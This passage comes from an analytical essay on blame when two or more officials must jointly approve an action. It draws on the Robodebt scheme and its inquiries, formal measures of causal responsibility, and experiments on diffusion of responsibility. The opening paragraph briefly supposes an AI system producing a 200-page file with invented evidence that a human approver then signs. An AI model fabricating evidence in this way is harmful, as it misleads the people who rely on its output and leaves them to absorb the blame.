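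In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the reverse danger, which she called a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. A second approver could easily end up in this position. Suppose an AI system produces a 200-page file, the invented evidence is on page 140, and the authority gives the lawyer ten minutes to read the file before he signs. An investigator can blame him too much because his signature is so easy to find, when the officials who set the ten-minute limit may deserve more of the blame.

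### When the hands are few and named

Joint authorization is a special case of the problem of many hands, and in some ways an easy one. The rule names the approvers in advance, there are usually two or three of them, and none can claim to have only advised. An investigator still has to find out what each approver knew and what each relied on the others to check.

It is often reasonable for one official to rely on another. Suppose a freeze is lawful only if the shopkeeper hid income and the statute allows a freeze for that amount. The head of enforcement vouches for the evidence, and the lawyer vouches for the law. There would be little point in using two specialists if each had to repeat the other's work. If the evidence turns out to be false, the lawyer has an honest excuse, provided that nothing in the file should have made him suspicious.

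The same division of labour can leave the motive for an order unchecked, because neither official vouches for it. An order with good evidence and a sound legal basis may go out because the shopkeeper supports an opposition newspaper. The lawyer can say that motives were not his concern, but not convincingly if he had noticed that five of the last six orders were against donors to the same newspaper.

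Officials may also rely on each other's approval. The head of enforcement may send over a doubtful file because he expects the lawyer to catch any problem, while the lawyer approves it because he assumes the head of enforcement would never send one. As a result, nobody checks the file. Although only two people sign, many others prepare what they sign, including the analysts who select the evidence and the company that supplies the software.

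### Robodebt and the missing legislation

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering alleged overpayments of welfare, shows how hard it can be to establish what officials knew. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used an automated calculation rather than modern AI. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. But entitlement depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

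Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year, her income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system would therefore treat her as having hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported no income.

The government recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). One of them was Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother who lost 11,500 dollars from her bank account without warning in 2017, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. The scheme was unlawful. Some of the officials behind it seem to have believed it was lawful, but investigators later found that dishonesty was also partly to blame.

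A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. It had legal advice from 2014 against the proposal and maintained that the government would need new legislation. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, was helping prepare the proposal for the cabinet committee that reviews spending. In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour concluded that Withnell always intended averaging to be central to the scheme. He nevertheless told two Social Services officers that the scheme would not involve it.

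The deception mattered because officials at Social Services could hardly object to something they believed had been dropped. It also made the 2014 advice seem to concern a different proposal. Cabinet approved the scheme without the legislation.

A second finding concerned an inquiry that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened in 2017, after the scheme had begun. Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the department's first response. In a second response, according to Kilgour, she knowingly gave the Ombudsman the misleading impression that a revised proposal had removed the need for legislation. Mason had feared that the heads of departments would shelter one another from inquiry. Wilson's conduct resembled this on a smaller scale, although Kilgour did not find that she and Withnell had acted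 together.

### The officials' accounts

Most of what we know comes from two bodies that could compel people to give evidence. The first was a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, who delivered a 990-page report in July 2023. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a new federal agency. They were Withnell, Wilson, three other senior public servants and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the proposal went to cabinet and later became prime minister.

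Morrison's defence was ignorance. Officials had told him early on that the scheme would need legislation, but the later cabinet papers indicated that it would not. Holmes found that he had failed to ask the obvious question of what had changed. Kilgour disagreed. In a passage that Morrison quotes in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), she wrote that he "was expected to rely on the advice of his department", as other ministers were. She attributed his failure to notice the problem to the two departments, particularly Social Services.

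On Thompson's criteria, the disagreement is about whether Morrison's ignorance was reasonable. Holmes thought the change in the papers should have prompted a question, while Kilgour thought a minister could take the papers at face value. Neither view is absurd, but if Kilgour is right, officials can relieve a minister of blame by keeping bad news from her, and a minister who prefers not to know has little reason to object. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* likewise argues that "I was not advised" gives ministers plausible deniability.

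Christian Porter, the next social services minister, told the Royal Commission that he had assumed the earlier cabinet approval process had dealt with legality. Holmes did not accept this as a rational basis for confidence, because Porter did not know what the cabinet papers had said about averaging. A second approver makes the same assumption when he treats an existing signature as proof that someone has checked.

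Stuart Robert, the minister responsible for the scheme in its last months, came closer to claiming that he had been compelled. He said he had defended the scheme in public despite his private doubts because cabinet ministers have to support government policy. Holmes replied that nothing compels a minister to say things he knows to be false. A minister who cannot defend a policy honestly can keep quiet or resign, and losing office is not the kind of threat that removes responsibility.

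Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services in 2015, described her failure to correct the misleading cabinet paper as an oversight, but Holmes found that she had known about the problem and stayed silent. The NACC later cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct. It had to decide only whether her conduct met the statutory definition of corruption, not whether she was blameless.

The lawyers' role also shows why "I only advised" is a weak defense. Lawyers at Social Services gave the correct warning in 2014 but could not make anyone act on it. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. Officials who leave unwelcome advice in draft can hardly claim not to know its contents. That same year, the new head of Human Services raised concerns about the scheme's legality with the department's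 chief counsel, Annette Musolino. She was among the six people Holmes referred, and the NACC cleared her too.

Withnell had the weakest excuse. Kilgour thought colleagues might have persuaded him by late February 2015 that the scheme did not need legislation, so she did not find that he had intended to mislead the cabinet committee. She also accepted that the circumstances might make him less morally culpable. But he had told Social Services something false about the facts, and a sincere belief about the law could not excuse that.

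### Naming without punishing

The NACC at first refused to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that in June 2024 the agency said the Royal Commission had already fully explored the six people's conduct and that the agency was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence. Hundreds of people complained. According to Monash Lens, the agency's inspector found the decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals, and the investigation began in April 2025.

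In significant new evidence, Withnell admitted to the NACC that he had drafted the changes that made it look as though the scheme would not use averaging. In March 2026 the NACC announced that he and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

Neither of them faced prosecution. Witnesses before the NACC cannot refuse to answer because they might incriminate themselves, and in exchange the law bars prosecutors from using their answers against them. Kilgour wrote that without Withnell's admissions there would be reasonable doubt about "the extent of his involvement and state of mind", which are close to Thompson's two criteria. The NACC could establish both because it could compel Withnell to answer.

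In a separate inquiry, the Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, reported in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times in all. It named Campbell and Renée Leon, who had succeeded her as head of Human Services. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* lists possible sanctions ranging from fines and reprimands to demotion, but these could apply only to people who still worked for the government. The state paid much more to settle a class action by the victims, although Morrison, then prime minister, did not admit legal liability, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*.

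By the time the NACC published its findings, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland could tell parliament that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission was over. In July 2026, *Australia's anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*, an opinion article in On Line Opinion, complained that no prosecution had followed.

Robodebt therefore counts against the claim that nobody can attribute responsibility in a large bureaucracy. Two investigations named individuals, described what each had done and explained why some of their excuses failed. But the finding against Withnell came about eleven years after his deception. The investigators needed legal powers that journalists and voters do not have, and even they disagreed about Morrison. The public had to take some of the conclusions on trust because the NACC heard its 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public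 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised this secrecy.

The case provides much less evidence about a formal rule of joint approval. Ministers approved the scheme collectively, but no rule required two named officials to approve each debt, and there was no similar scheme with a single approver for comparison. Signed approvals from both departments might have settled the extent of each official's involvement much sooner, but they would not have shown who knew that the scheme still used averaging. Withnell evidently thought the agreement of Social Services was important enough to lie for, which suggests that a second department can be a real obstacle. If Social Services officers had held a formal veto, he would have had even more reason to deceive them.

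## Which approvers count as causes under each voting rule

Even with a reliable account of what each official did and knew, which the Robodebt inquiries took years to assemble, an investigator may be unable to say whose approval caused the action. The answer depends on the voting rule and on how she defines a cause.

In this example, the tax authority has replaced its two approvers with a panel of five, and the panel has approved a politically motivated freeze of the shopkeeper's accounts. Under Thompson's but-for test, an official's approval caused the freeze only if the panel would not have approved the freeze without it.

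Under a unanimity rule, all five approvals are therefore causes. Under a majority rule, each of the three approvals is a cause if the vote was 3–2, but no approval is a cause if it was 4–1 or 5–0. Under an any-one rule, a lone approval is a cause, but if two or more officials approve, none of their approvals is.

Under the majority rule, if three officials push the freeze through against two objectors, each of the three counts as a cause. If they win the objectors over before the vote, none of the five counts as a cause, even though more officials now support the abuse.

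### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) avoid this result with a looser test in *Responsibility and Blame*. Roughly, an approval is a cause if the order would have depended on it had some of the other votes been different. If two of the five officials in the 5–0 majority vote had refused, the vote would have been 3–2 and each remaining approval would have been pivotal. Any of the five approvals could be among those three, so all five are causes.

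They also measure how far each vote was from being pivotal. If *m* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make an official's vote pivotal, her degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *m*). In their example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any single vote for him became pivotal, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If he had won 6–5, each of his six voters would have a degree of 1, and the five who voted against him would have a degree of 0.

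On an approval panel, *m* is simply the number of approvals beyond those the rule requires. If the rule requires *k* approvals and *a* officials approve, each approver's degree is 1/(1 + *a* − *k*). For the panel of five, this gives:

| Rule | Vote | But-for causes | Each approver's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 5–0 | 5 | 1 |
| Majority | 3–2 | 3 | 1 |
| Majority | 4–1 | 0 | 1/2 |
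| Majority | 5–0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any-one | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| Any-one | 5–0 | 0 | 1/5 |

The pattern reverses for refusals. If all five officials refuse an order under a unanimity rule, four of them would have to switch before the fifth refusal became pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. Under an any-one rule, each would have a degree of 1. Unanimity therefore gives every approver full responsibility for an order that goes out, but it lets an official who blocks a lawful freeze of a friend's accounts lower his degree by persuading colleagues to refuse too.

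The timing of the votes can also matter. Suppose the authority uses an any-one rule, and its software sends the order as soon as one approval arrives. The head of enforcement approves at 4:10 and the lawyer at 4:15. If we count only votes, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though the order had already been sent when the lawyer approved it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a simple model that records only who threw, both throws are causes. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is the only cause, and her degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1.

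An investigator therefore has to decide how much detail to include in the model before she can calculate anything. Halpern (2014) considers this an advantage of the approach in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. People who accept the same definition of causation but disagree about who caused something can argue about which model describes the events better. At the tax authority, a log with exact times would settle that argument.

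### Whether a lower degree means less blame

On the panel of five, the officials' degrees add up to 5 under a unanimity rule, 3 after a 3–2 majority vote and 1⅔ after a 5–0 majority vote. Because the total varies, a degree of 1/3 does not mean that an official deserves a third of the blame. Nor do the degrees support Hamilton's assumption that a group divides a fixed amount of censure among its members.

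Treating these degrees as degrees of blame would also reward conspirators for recruiting others. Three officials who plan the freeze and outvote two honest colleagues each have a degree of 1. If they bribe the other two to join them, each official's degree falls to 1/3, although the original three have now done something worse. Under a unanimity rule, they could not reduce their degrees this way, because every approval is necessary.

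Chockler and Halpern do not claim to measure moral responsibility because, they say, their definitions deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives open to him, both of which seem necessary for a moral judgement. They define a separate degree of blame, roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what he knew when he acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

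This measure gives mixed results for joint authorization. Suppose the authority again has two approvers and a unanimity rule. The head of enforcement signs a doubtful order, thinking there is a 90 percent chance that the lawyer will refuse it, but the lawyer approves it. The head of enforcement has a degree of responsibility of 1 but a degree of blame of only 0.1. If he had known that the lawyer signs everything, his degree of blame would have been 1. It seems less reckless to send a doubtful file to a careful colleague than to a careless one. But his degree of blame would still be 0.1 if he had invented the evidence and merely expected to fail, and a forger's blame should not fall to a tenth because he underestimated his chances of success.

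Chockler and Halpern suggest that a court might use what a person should have known instead of what he believed. This standard would cover an official who claims to have trusted a colleague who had approved the last fifty files without reading them, but not the forger, whose estimate may have been reasonable.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) uses the NESS test for causation, under which a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set", and does not try to divide or measure responsibility. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, and any two of them could have lifted it. No single walker was necessary, but any two form a sufficient set in which both are necessary, so each of the three helped to cause the rescue. In the 5–0 majority vote, any three approvals form such a set, and every official's approval belongs to at least one, so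 all five officials are causes.

Braham and van Hees then ask whether the person could reasonably have acted in a way that was less likely to make him a cause. They imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment, one of whom was certain to shoot whatever the other did. The other sniper could not have saved the victim, but he is responsible for the killing because he could have avoided taking part in it. Likewise, any member of the panel who says "It would have happened without me" after a 5–0 vote is right that he could not have prevented the freeze, but he could have refused to take part in it.

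For deciding whom to blame, this seems better than the degree of responsibility, because having more approvers does not excuse any of them. The degree of responsibility is still useful for finding out who could have stopped the order. Whether observers actually blame a pivotal official more than a superfluous one is a separate question for experiments.

An official who voted against the freeze is not one of its causes if the investigator considers only the vote. Braham and van Hees point out that the investigator may also have to consider what happened before the vote. For example, if the panel could not have met without the official, he may share responsibility for the freeze even though he voted against it.

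### Decisions that every member opposed

Even this broader account may leave some decisions with nobody responsible. Suppose a panel of three officials does not vote on the freeze itself. Instead, the rules require a majority vote on each of three findings, and the order goes out if all three pass. The officials' opinions are as follows:

| Official | Did she hide income? | Is the amount large enough? | Might she move the money? | Should the freeze go ahead? |
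|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Each finding passes by two votes to one, so the order goes out even though all three officials think it should not. The philosopher Philip Pettit described a case with this structure, in which employees vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. He argued that no individual employee is responsible for the result and that outsiders can blame only the group. If he is right, the case is a responsibility gap, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void.

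Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted no on every question, including those where he believed the answer was yes. If that was a reasonable option, all three are responsible and there is no void. In the 2009 paper they leave open whether it was reasonable, and admit that such tactical voting is harder to defend when members serve as experts on matters of fact. In a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, they say the option is reasonable. But tax officials who make findings of fact surely have a duty to give honest answers, so Pettit's worry seems justified for a panel like this one. The authority can easily prevent the problem by also asking each official to approve or refuse the order itself, and in the example all three would refuse.

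The later paper is mainly about a different problem, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Suppose a university department must hire Alice, Ben or Charlie. Alice and Ben are voting theorists, Charlie is an econometrician, and Ben and Charlie are men. The committee's votes are tied until the chairman's vote gives the job to Ben. A member who voted for Alice is then responsible for hiring a voting theorist but not for hiring a man, while a member who voted for Charlie is responsible for hiring a man but not for hiring a voting theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature of the result.

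Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome regardless of what the others do. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids or a dictator. Fragmentation makes responsibility harder to see, however, because members who want to avoid blame can argue about which features of the outcome matter most.

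The proof assumes at least three possible outcomes, so it does not directly apply to a simple approval. If the only question is whether to freeze the accounts, the decision has no separate features for different officials to be responsible for. On Braham and van Hees's account, there is normally no responsibility void either, as long as at least one approver could reasonably have refused. Responsibility can fragment when officials choose between, say, freezing nothing, freezing the business account and freezing everything. An authority that wants clear responsibility therefore has a reason to ask its approvers for a yes or no on one specific order.

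### Procedures with exactly one person responsible

A stricter definition of responsibility seems to yield a mathematical proof of Hamilton's point. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count a person as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point in the process, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They base this on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, which they take from a 1969 article by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it to argue against it.

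Naumov and Tao say that a procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if it can produce an outcome for which two or more people are responsible. The phrase usually means that people feel less responsible or are assigned less responsibility, but this definition requires neither. Their companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), deals with procedures that can produce an outcome for which nobody is responsible.

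Both papers use the idea of an elected dictatorship. Naumov and Tao call someone a dictator at a given point if she can force any result still possible, whatever the others do. In an elected dictatorship, however the procedure unfolds, it reaches a point where somebody is a dictator. For example, the head of enforcement might have no vote on a freeze but choose whether the lawyer or the auditor will decide it alone. The official chosen is then a dictator, although nobody was one at the start.

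Naumov and Tao prove three main results:

1. Any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship.
2. If such a procedure involves only two people, one of them is a dictator from the start.
3. A procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

Diffusion is hard to avoid even in a simple case. Suppose the head of enforcement can either stop a freeze order himself or pass it to the lawyer, who can approve or refuse it. If the lawyer approves, both are responsible for the freeze because either could have prevented it. To avoid this overlap, the authority must take away one official's power to stop the order. It could let the head of enforcement choose only who decides, as in the example with the auditor. But with only two officials, one of them can always make himself the person who decides, so he controls the result from the beginning.

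The two results on diffusion apply only when people act one after another and know everything that has already happened. The result on gaps also covers simultaneous votes, but it assumes that everyone knows the outcome of earlier steps and that the decision is a yes or a no.

Naumov and Tao mention that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without creating a dictator. It never makes two people responsible because it never makes anyone individually responsible. As they explain in their companion paper, no member of such a committee can guarantee either result alone.

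### Two officials under a unanimity rule

In the tax authority's original arrangement, the head of enforcement decides first, and the lawyer sees his answer. Naumov and Tao's definition gives the following results:

- **Both approve.** The head of enforcement could have prevented the freeze by refusing, and so could the lawyer. Both are responsible, so there is diffusion.
- **The head of enforcement refuses.** There is no freeze, and the lawyer never gets to decide. The head of enforcement could not have guaranteed a freeze, because the lawyer might have refused it. Nobody is responsible, so there is a gap.
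- **The head of enforcement approves and the lawyer refuses.** The lawyer could have guaranteed the freeze by approving it, so he alone is responsible for the fact that there is none.

Naumov and Tao describe the same structure in some of the American colonies, where the assembly could pass a bill and the English king could veto it. If a bill became law, the assembly and the king were both responsible for it.

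Making the decisions simultaneous changes only the last case. The lawyer can no longer be sure that his approval would produce a freeze, so nobody is responsible when he refuses. If both approve, both are still responsible. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. After the president authorizes a launch, two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. If the missiles launch, the president and both officers are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. If the president or either officer declines, nobody is responsible for the missiles not launching. More generally, Jiang and Naumov (2025) add in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that if diffusion exists when people act simultaneously, making them act in a fixed order cannot remove it.

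Jiang and Naumov give an example of a harmful responsibility gap after a refusal. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused. The governor could not overrule the board, so on this definition nobody is responsible for the execution.

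This problem comes largely from the definition. Jiang and Naumov note that logicians also study responsibility for "seeing to it" that something happens. The board's refusal guaranteed that the prisoner would die, so the board is responsible in that sense, which seems much closer to what most people would say.

The strict definition gives an even odder result under an any-one rule. Suppose the head of enforcement approves the freeze and the lawyer does not. Under this definition, the head of enforcement is not responsible, because if he had refused, the lawyer could have approved it instead. Thompson was wary of officials who say that someone else would have done the same thing, but this definition excuses an official even when someone else merely could have done it.

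This definition of responsibility can also include an innocent person. The lawyer who approved a freeze because of a forged file counts as responsible because he could have refused. The companion paper adds the condition that the person must have known which choice would prevent the result. In its example, a man who draws one of two straws without knowing which is short is not responsible for the result. This condition does not excuse the lawyer, because he knew that refusing would stop the freeze, even though he did not know of any reason to refuse.

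### Two culprits are not a hidden culprit

Naumov and Tao treat it as a defect when two officials are both fully responsible, so with two officials, the only way to avoid diffusion in their sense is to let one control the decision. Hamilton also argued for a single executive, but his complaint was that the public could not find the culprit. When two officials approve an abusive freeze under a unanimity rule, there may be two culprits, but the public knows whose approvals were necessary. Neither official is less responsible because the other is responsible too, and Mill thought the same about officials who must concur.

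Jiang and Naumov anticipate the reply that having more people to blame means more accountability. They say diffusion often leads to a "circle of blame", in which people accuse one another, and to the bystander effect, in which people who see something wrong leave it to others to intervene. These would be serious problems, but they are claims about how people behave, which no theorem about strategies can establish. The theorems on diffusion also assume that each official knows what the earlier ones did, and they do not cover what outsiders can find out, so they leave out the secrecy and deception on which much of Hamilton's argument depends.

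An example in Naumov and Tao's paper on gaps shows how different the two concerns are. A university dean can decide a question himself or give it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. Because the dean could have forced either result at the start, he alone is responsible for whatever the committee decides. Formally this is ideal, since exactly one person is responsible for every outcome. But Naumov and Tao introduce the example by noting that administrators like to delegate unpopular decisions to committees. A dean who does this uses the committee as a screen, in Bentham's sense. A minister who wanted the shopkeeper's accounts frozen could do the same by sending the file to a panel she expected to approve it.

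## Why officials may approve together what they would refuse alone

A lawyer who would never freeze a shopkeeper's accounts on his own authority may still approve it if a colleague signs too. If so, sharing the decision has made him more willing to do wrong, regardless of whom the public later blames.

Psychologists first studied this kind of diffusion in people who fail to help. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané coined the term "bystander effect" for their finding that people are less likely to help someone in need when others are present. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports that a 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues found the effect in 70 percent of studies. Unlike a bystander, who may not realise that there is an emergency and may take other people's calm as a sign that there is none, an approver has been given a file and has to answer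 yes or no.

Sharing a decision could make an official more willing to approve something wrong for at least two reasons. He may believe that his refusal would make no difference, or he may know that it would but feel less guilty because someone else is approving too. A voting rule can remove the first reason by making his vote decisive, but it may not affect the second.

### When refusing seems pointless

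Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied the first reason by offering people money to let mice die. Of their 252 subjects, mostly students, 124 decided alone. Each could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10 whatever the others did, and all eight mice were gassed if even one person agreed. Nobody knew what the others had chosen.

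Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 percent agreed, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups. The statistical evidence for this difference is only moderate (*p* = 0.04), but the difference may understate the effect of deciding in a group, because group members were agreeing to eight deaths instead of one.

All the groups' mice died, but nearly all of them would have died even if people had been no more willing to kill in a group than alone. A group's mice survived only if all eight members refused. If each member had refused at the 54 percent rate of people deciding alone, that would have happened in only 0.54⁸, or about 0.7 percent, of groups.

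Falk and colleagues explain the subjects' choices with a simple condition. Count the value of €10 to a subject as 1, and let *c* be the moral cost to her of the mice's deaths, in the same units. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that she is pivotal, which in this experiment means that all seven others refuse. If she agrees, she ends up with 1 − *c*. If she refuses, she gets no money and the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so she ends up with −(1 − *p*)*c* on average. Agreeing is at least as good for her when

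1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *c* ≤ 1/*p*.

Someone deciding alone is certain to be pivotal (*p* = 1), so she agrees only if the €10 matters at least as much to her as avoiding the immoral outcome. In a group, if she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone else will refuse, she agrees even when avoiding that outcome matters ten times as much to her as the money. Each person who becomes willing to agree also makes the others less likely to be pivotal, which can give some of them a reason to agree too.

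The subjects' beliefs fit this account. Those who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal agreed much more often than those who thought they might be. People who wanted the money could have talked themselves into believing that their refusal was pointless, so Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders in a second experiment to estimate the chance of being pivotal. The outsiders, who had no choice to justify, gave similar estimates on average. However, 17.9 percent of the mouse subjects who were certain they were not pivotal still refused the money.

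The second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. A person deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity. In groups of eight, one person taking the money destroyed a joint donation of €120. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 percent took the money, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups, and every group lost its donation. In another version, group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95 percent of those who chose later took the money.

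In these groups, one member's approval was enough to decide for the whole group, the reverse of a veto. Falk and colleagues compare this to a citizen who wants an illegitimate permit and needs to find only one official who will take a bribe. An official who suspects that her colleagues are corrupt may decide that refusing would lose her the money and protect nobody.

### How a veto changes the calculation

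The same condition can be worked out for other voting rules, as long as the official gains something just by approving, such as the goodwill of a minister who wants the freeze. Take a panel of five, and suppose each of the other four decides independently. An official's chance of being pivotal then depends on the rule and on what she expects from her colleagues:

| Rule | Each colleague is 90% likely to approve | Each colleague is 10% likely to approve |
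|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 66% | 0.01% |
| Majority | 5% | 5% |
| Any-one | 0.01% | 66% |

If her colleagues are likely to approve, a unanimity rule largely removes the excuse that the freeze would have happened without her. She would then approve only if the moral burden were at most about 1.5 times her gain. That limit rises to about 21 times under a majority rule and 10,000 times if one official's approval is enough. In the tax authority's original arrangement, the lawyer signs second and knows that his signature decides the outcome, so by this calculation he should be as reluctant as someone deciding alone.

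Requiring unanimity can also fail (top right of the table). An official who expects her colleagues to refuse can approve the order to please the minister and rely on them to stop it. If all five officials reason this way, the order goes out.

The calculation changes if an official gains only when the order takes effect, for example because he wants to hurt the opposition newspaper. Under a unanimity rule, a colleague's refusal would then prevent both the harm and his gain. The chance of a refusal reduces the expected harm and the expected gain by the same proportion, so he should approve exactly the orders he would have approved alone. If he is still more willing to approve jointly, something other than the chance of a refusal must explain it.

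### Less guilt with an active partner

Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, found such a change in an experiment with 197 students in Castellón, Spain. A receiver had to choose one of ten options without seeing the payoffs, guided only by a message from a sender. One option paid everyone €10. Another paid the receiver only €3 and usually paid the sender more than €10. The other eight paid the receiver nothing. The message recommended either the fair option or the unfair one. In some sessions, the message for the unfair option falsely promised the receiver €10. In others, it truthfully promised €3, which was still better for the receiver than guessing. Nearly all receivers followed the message.

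Behnk and colleagues had some senders choose a message alone and others choose with a partner. Partners could not communicate, and the harmful message went out only if both chose it, so either could block it. All senders chose a message at each of 14 payments, which showed how much extra money they needed before choosing the harmful one. Senders with a partner required €1.40 less on average than senders alone, a large difference given that the average for all senders was €3.28. The difference was about the same whether the harmful message was honest or a lie.

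Behnk and colleagues note that theories based on being pivotal do not clearly predict this result, because any sender could guarantee the fair message by choosing it. The senders' feelings offer a better explanation. Those who had sent the harmful message rated their guilt at 4.23 on a seven-point scale if they had acted alone, but at 2.68 if they had acted with a partner. The guilt figures come from few people, because only 17 of the 39 single senders and 11 of the 38 pairs actually sent the harmful message. (Pairs sent it less often despite being more willing, since either partner could block it.)

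Senders also rated the harmful message more acceptable when two people chose it (2.97 out of 5) than when one person did (2.33). Receivers also rated it higher when two people chose it (3.08 compared with 2.60), although that difference was borderline statistically significant. Receivers had no obvious motive to excuse people who might be cheating them. *Shifting normative beliefs* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2022), the published version, therefore puts more weight on the explanation that people behave worse in groups because everyone involved finds the bad behaviour more acceptable, rather than because they expect good behaviour less often.

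In a further version, the partner received the same money and delivered the message, but had no say in choosing it. Senders then required €3.95 on average to send the lie, which was not significantly different from the €3.43 required by single senders. Senders with an active partner had required only €2.10. Neither a wish to earn money for the partner nor simply having company can therefore explain the effect, because the partner has to take part in the decision.

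These results support Mill's claim that officials feel almost absolved when their colleagues formally agree to an act. They also suggest that having a co-signatory may ease an official's conscience more than having a clerk who only sends the order. It is less clear how advisers compare, because they influence the decision without having a vote.

Behnk and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007). People dividing money in pairs chose more selfishly than people deciding alone, although the unfair division took effect only if both members of the pair chose it. The wider evidence on groups is mixed. In some experiments, groups that decided jointly were more generous or more honest than individuals, perhaps because the members could argue with each other. An approval panel that meets to discuss its files might therefore behave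 differently from two officials who never speak.

### Leaving the refusal to someone else

If the lawyer refuses, he may anger the head of enforcement, delay his own promotion or spend a week defending his decision. Under a unanimity rule one refusal is enough to stop an order, so each official who wants it stopped would prefer that a colleague refuse and face these consequences.

Campos-Mercade studied this problem with 378 subjects in Hamburg. A recipient started with nothing, and one, two or three other people started with €10 each. Any of them could pay €3 to ensure the recipient received €5, and further payments added nothing. People paid 56 percent of the time when they were the only one who could, 43 percent when one other person could also pay, and 36 percent when two others could.

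People were also less likely to pay when they thought the others in their group were generous. Campos-Mercade identified the subjects who had paid when first deciding alone, then told them how many people in their pool of six had done the same. In groups of three, 60 percent of these subjects paid when most of the pool had not paid before, but only 40 percent paid when most had.

Whether a group does worse than one person depends on how common honest officials are. Suppose an honest official values stopping an abusive freeze at 10 points and would lose 3 points by refusing to approve it. He always refuses when he decides alone. If two honest officials share the decision and cannot coordinate, the equilibrium in Campos-Mercade's model is for each to refuse 70 percent of the time. There is then a 30 percent chance that the other will not refuse, so refusing gains each official 30 percent of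 10 points on average, which equals the 3 points he loses. Both fail to refuse 9 percent of the time, and the freeze goes ahead although both wanted to stop it.

Now suppose that each official has only a 50 percent chance of being honest. Honest officials can no longer count on each other, so they always refuse. An official deciding alone stops the freeze half the time, while two officials stop it 75 percent of the time.

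The Hamburg results followed this pattern. When all six people in the pool had paid before, the recipient was 18 percentage points more likely to get the money from one person than from a group of two. When only one of the six had paid before, the recipient was 19 points more likely to get it from the group. The advantage switched from the group to the single person when about five in six had paid before. Campos-Mercade (2022), the published version, has the same general conclusion.

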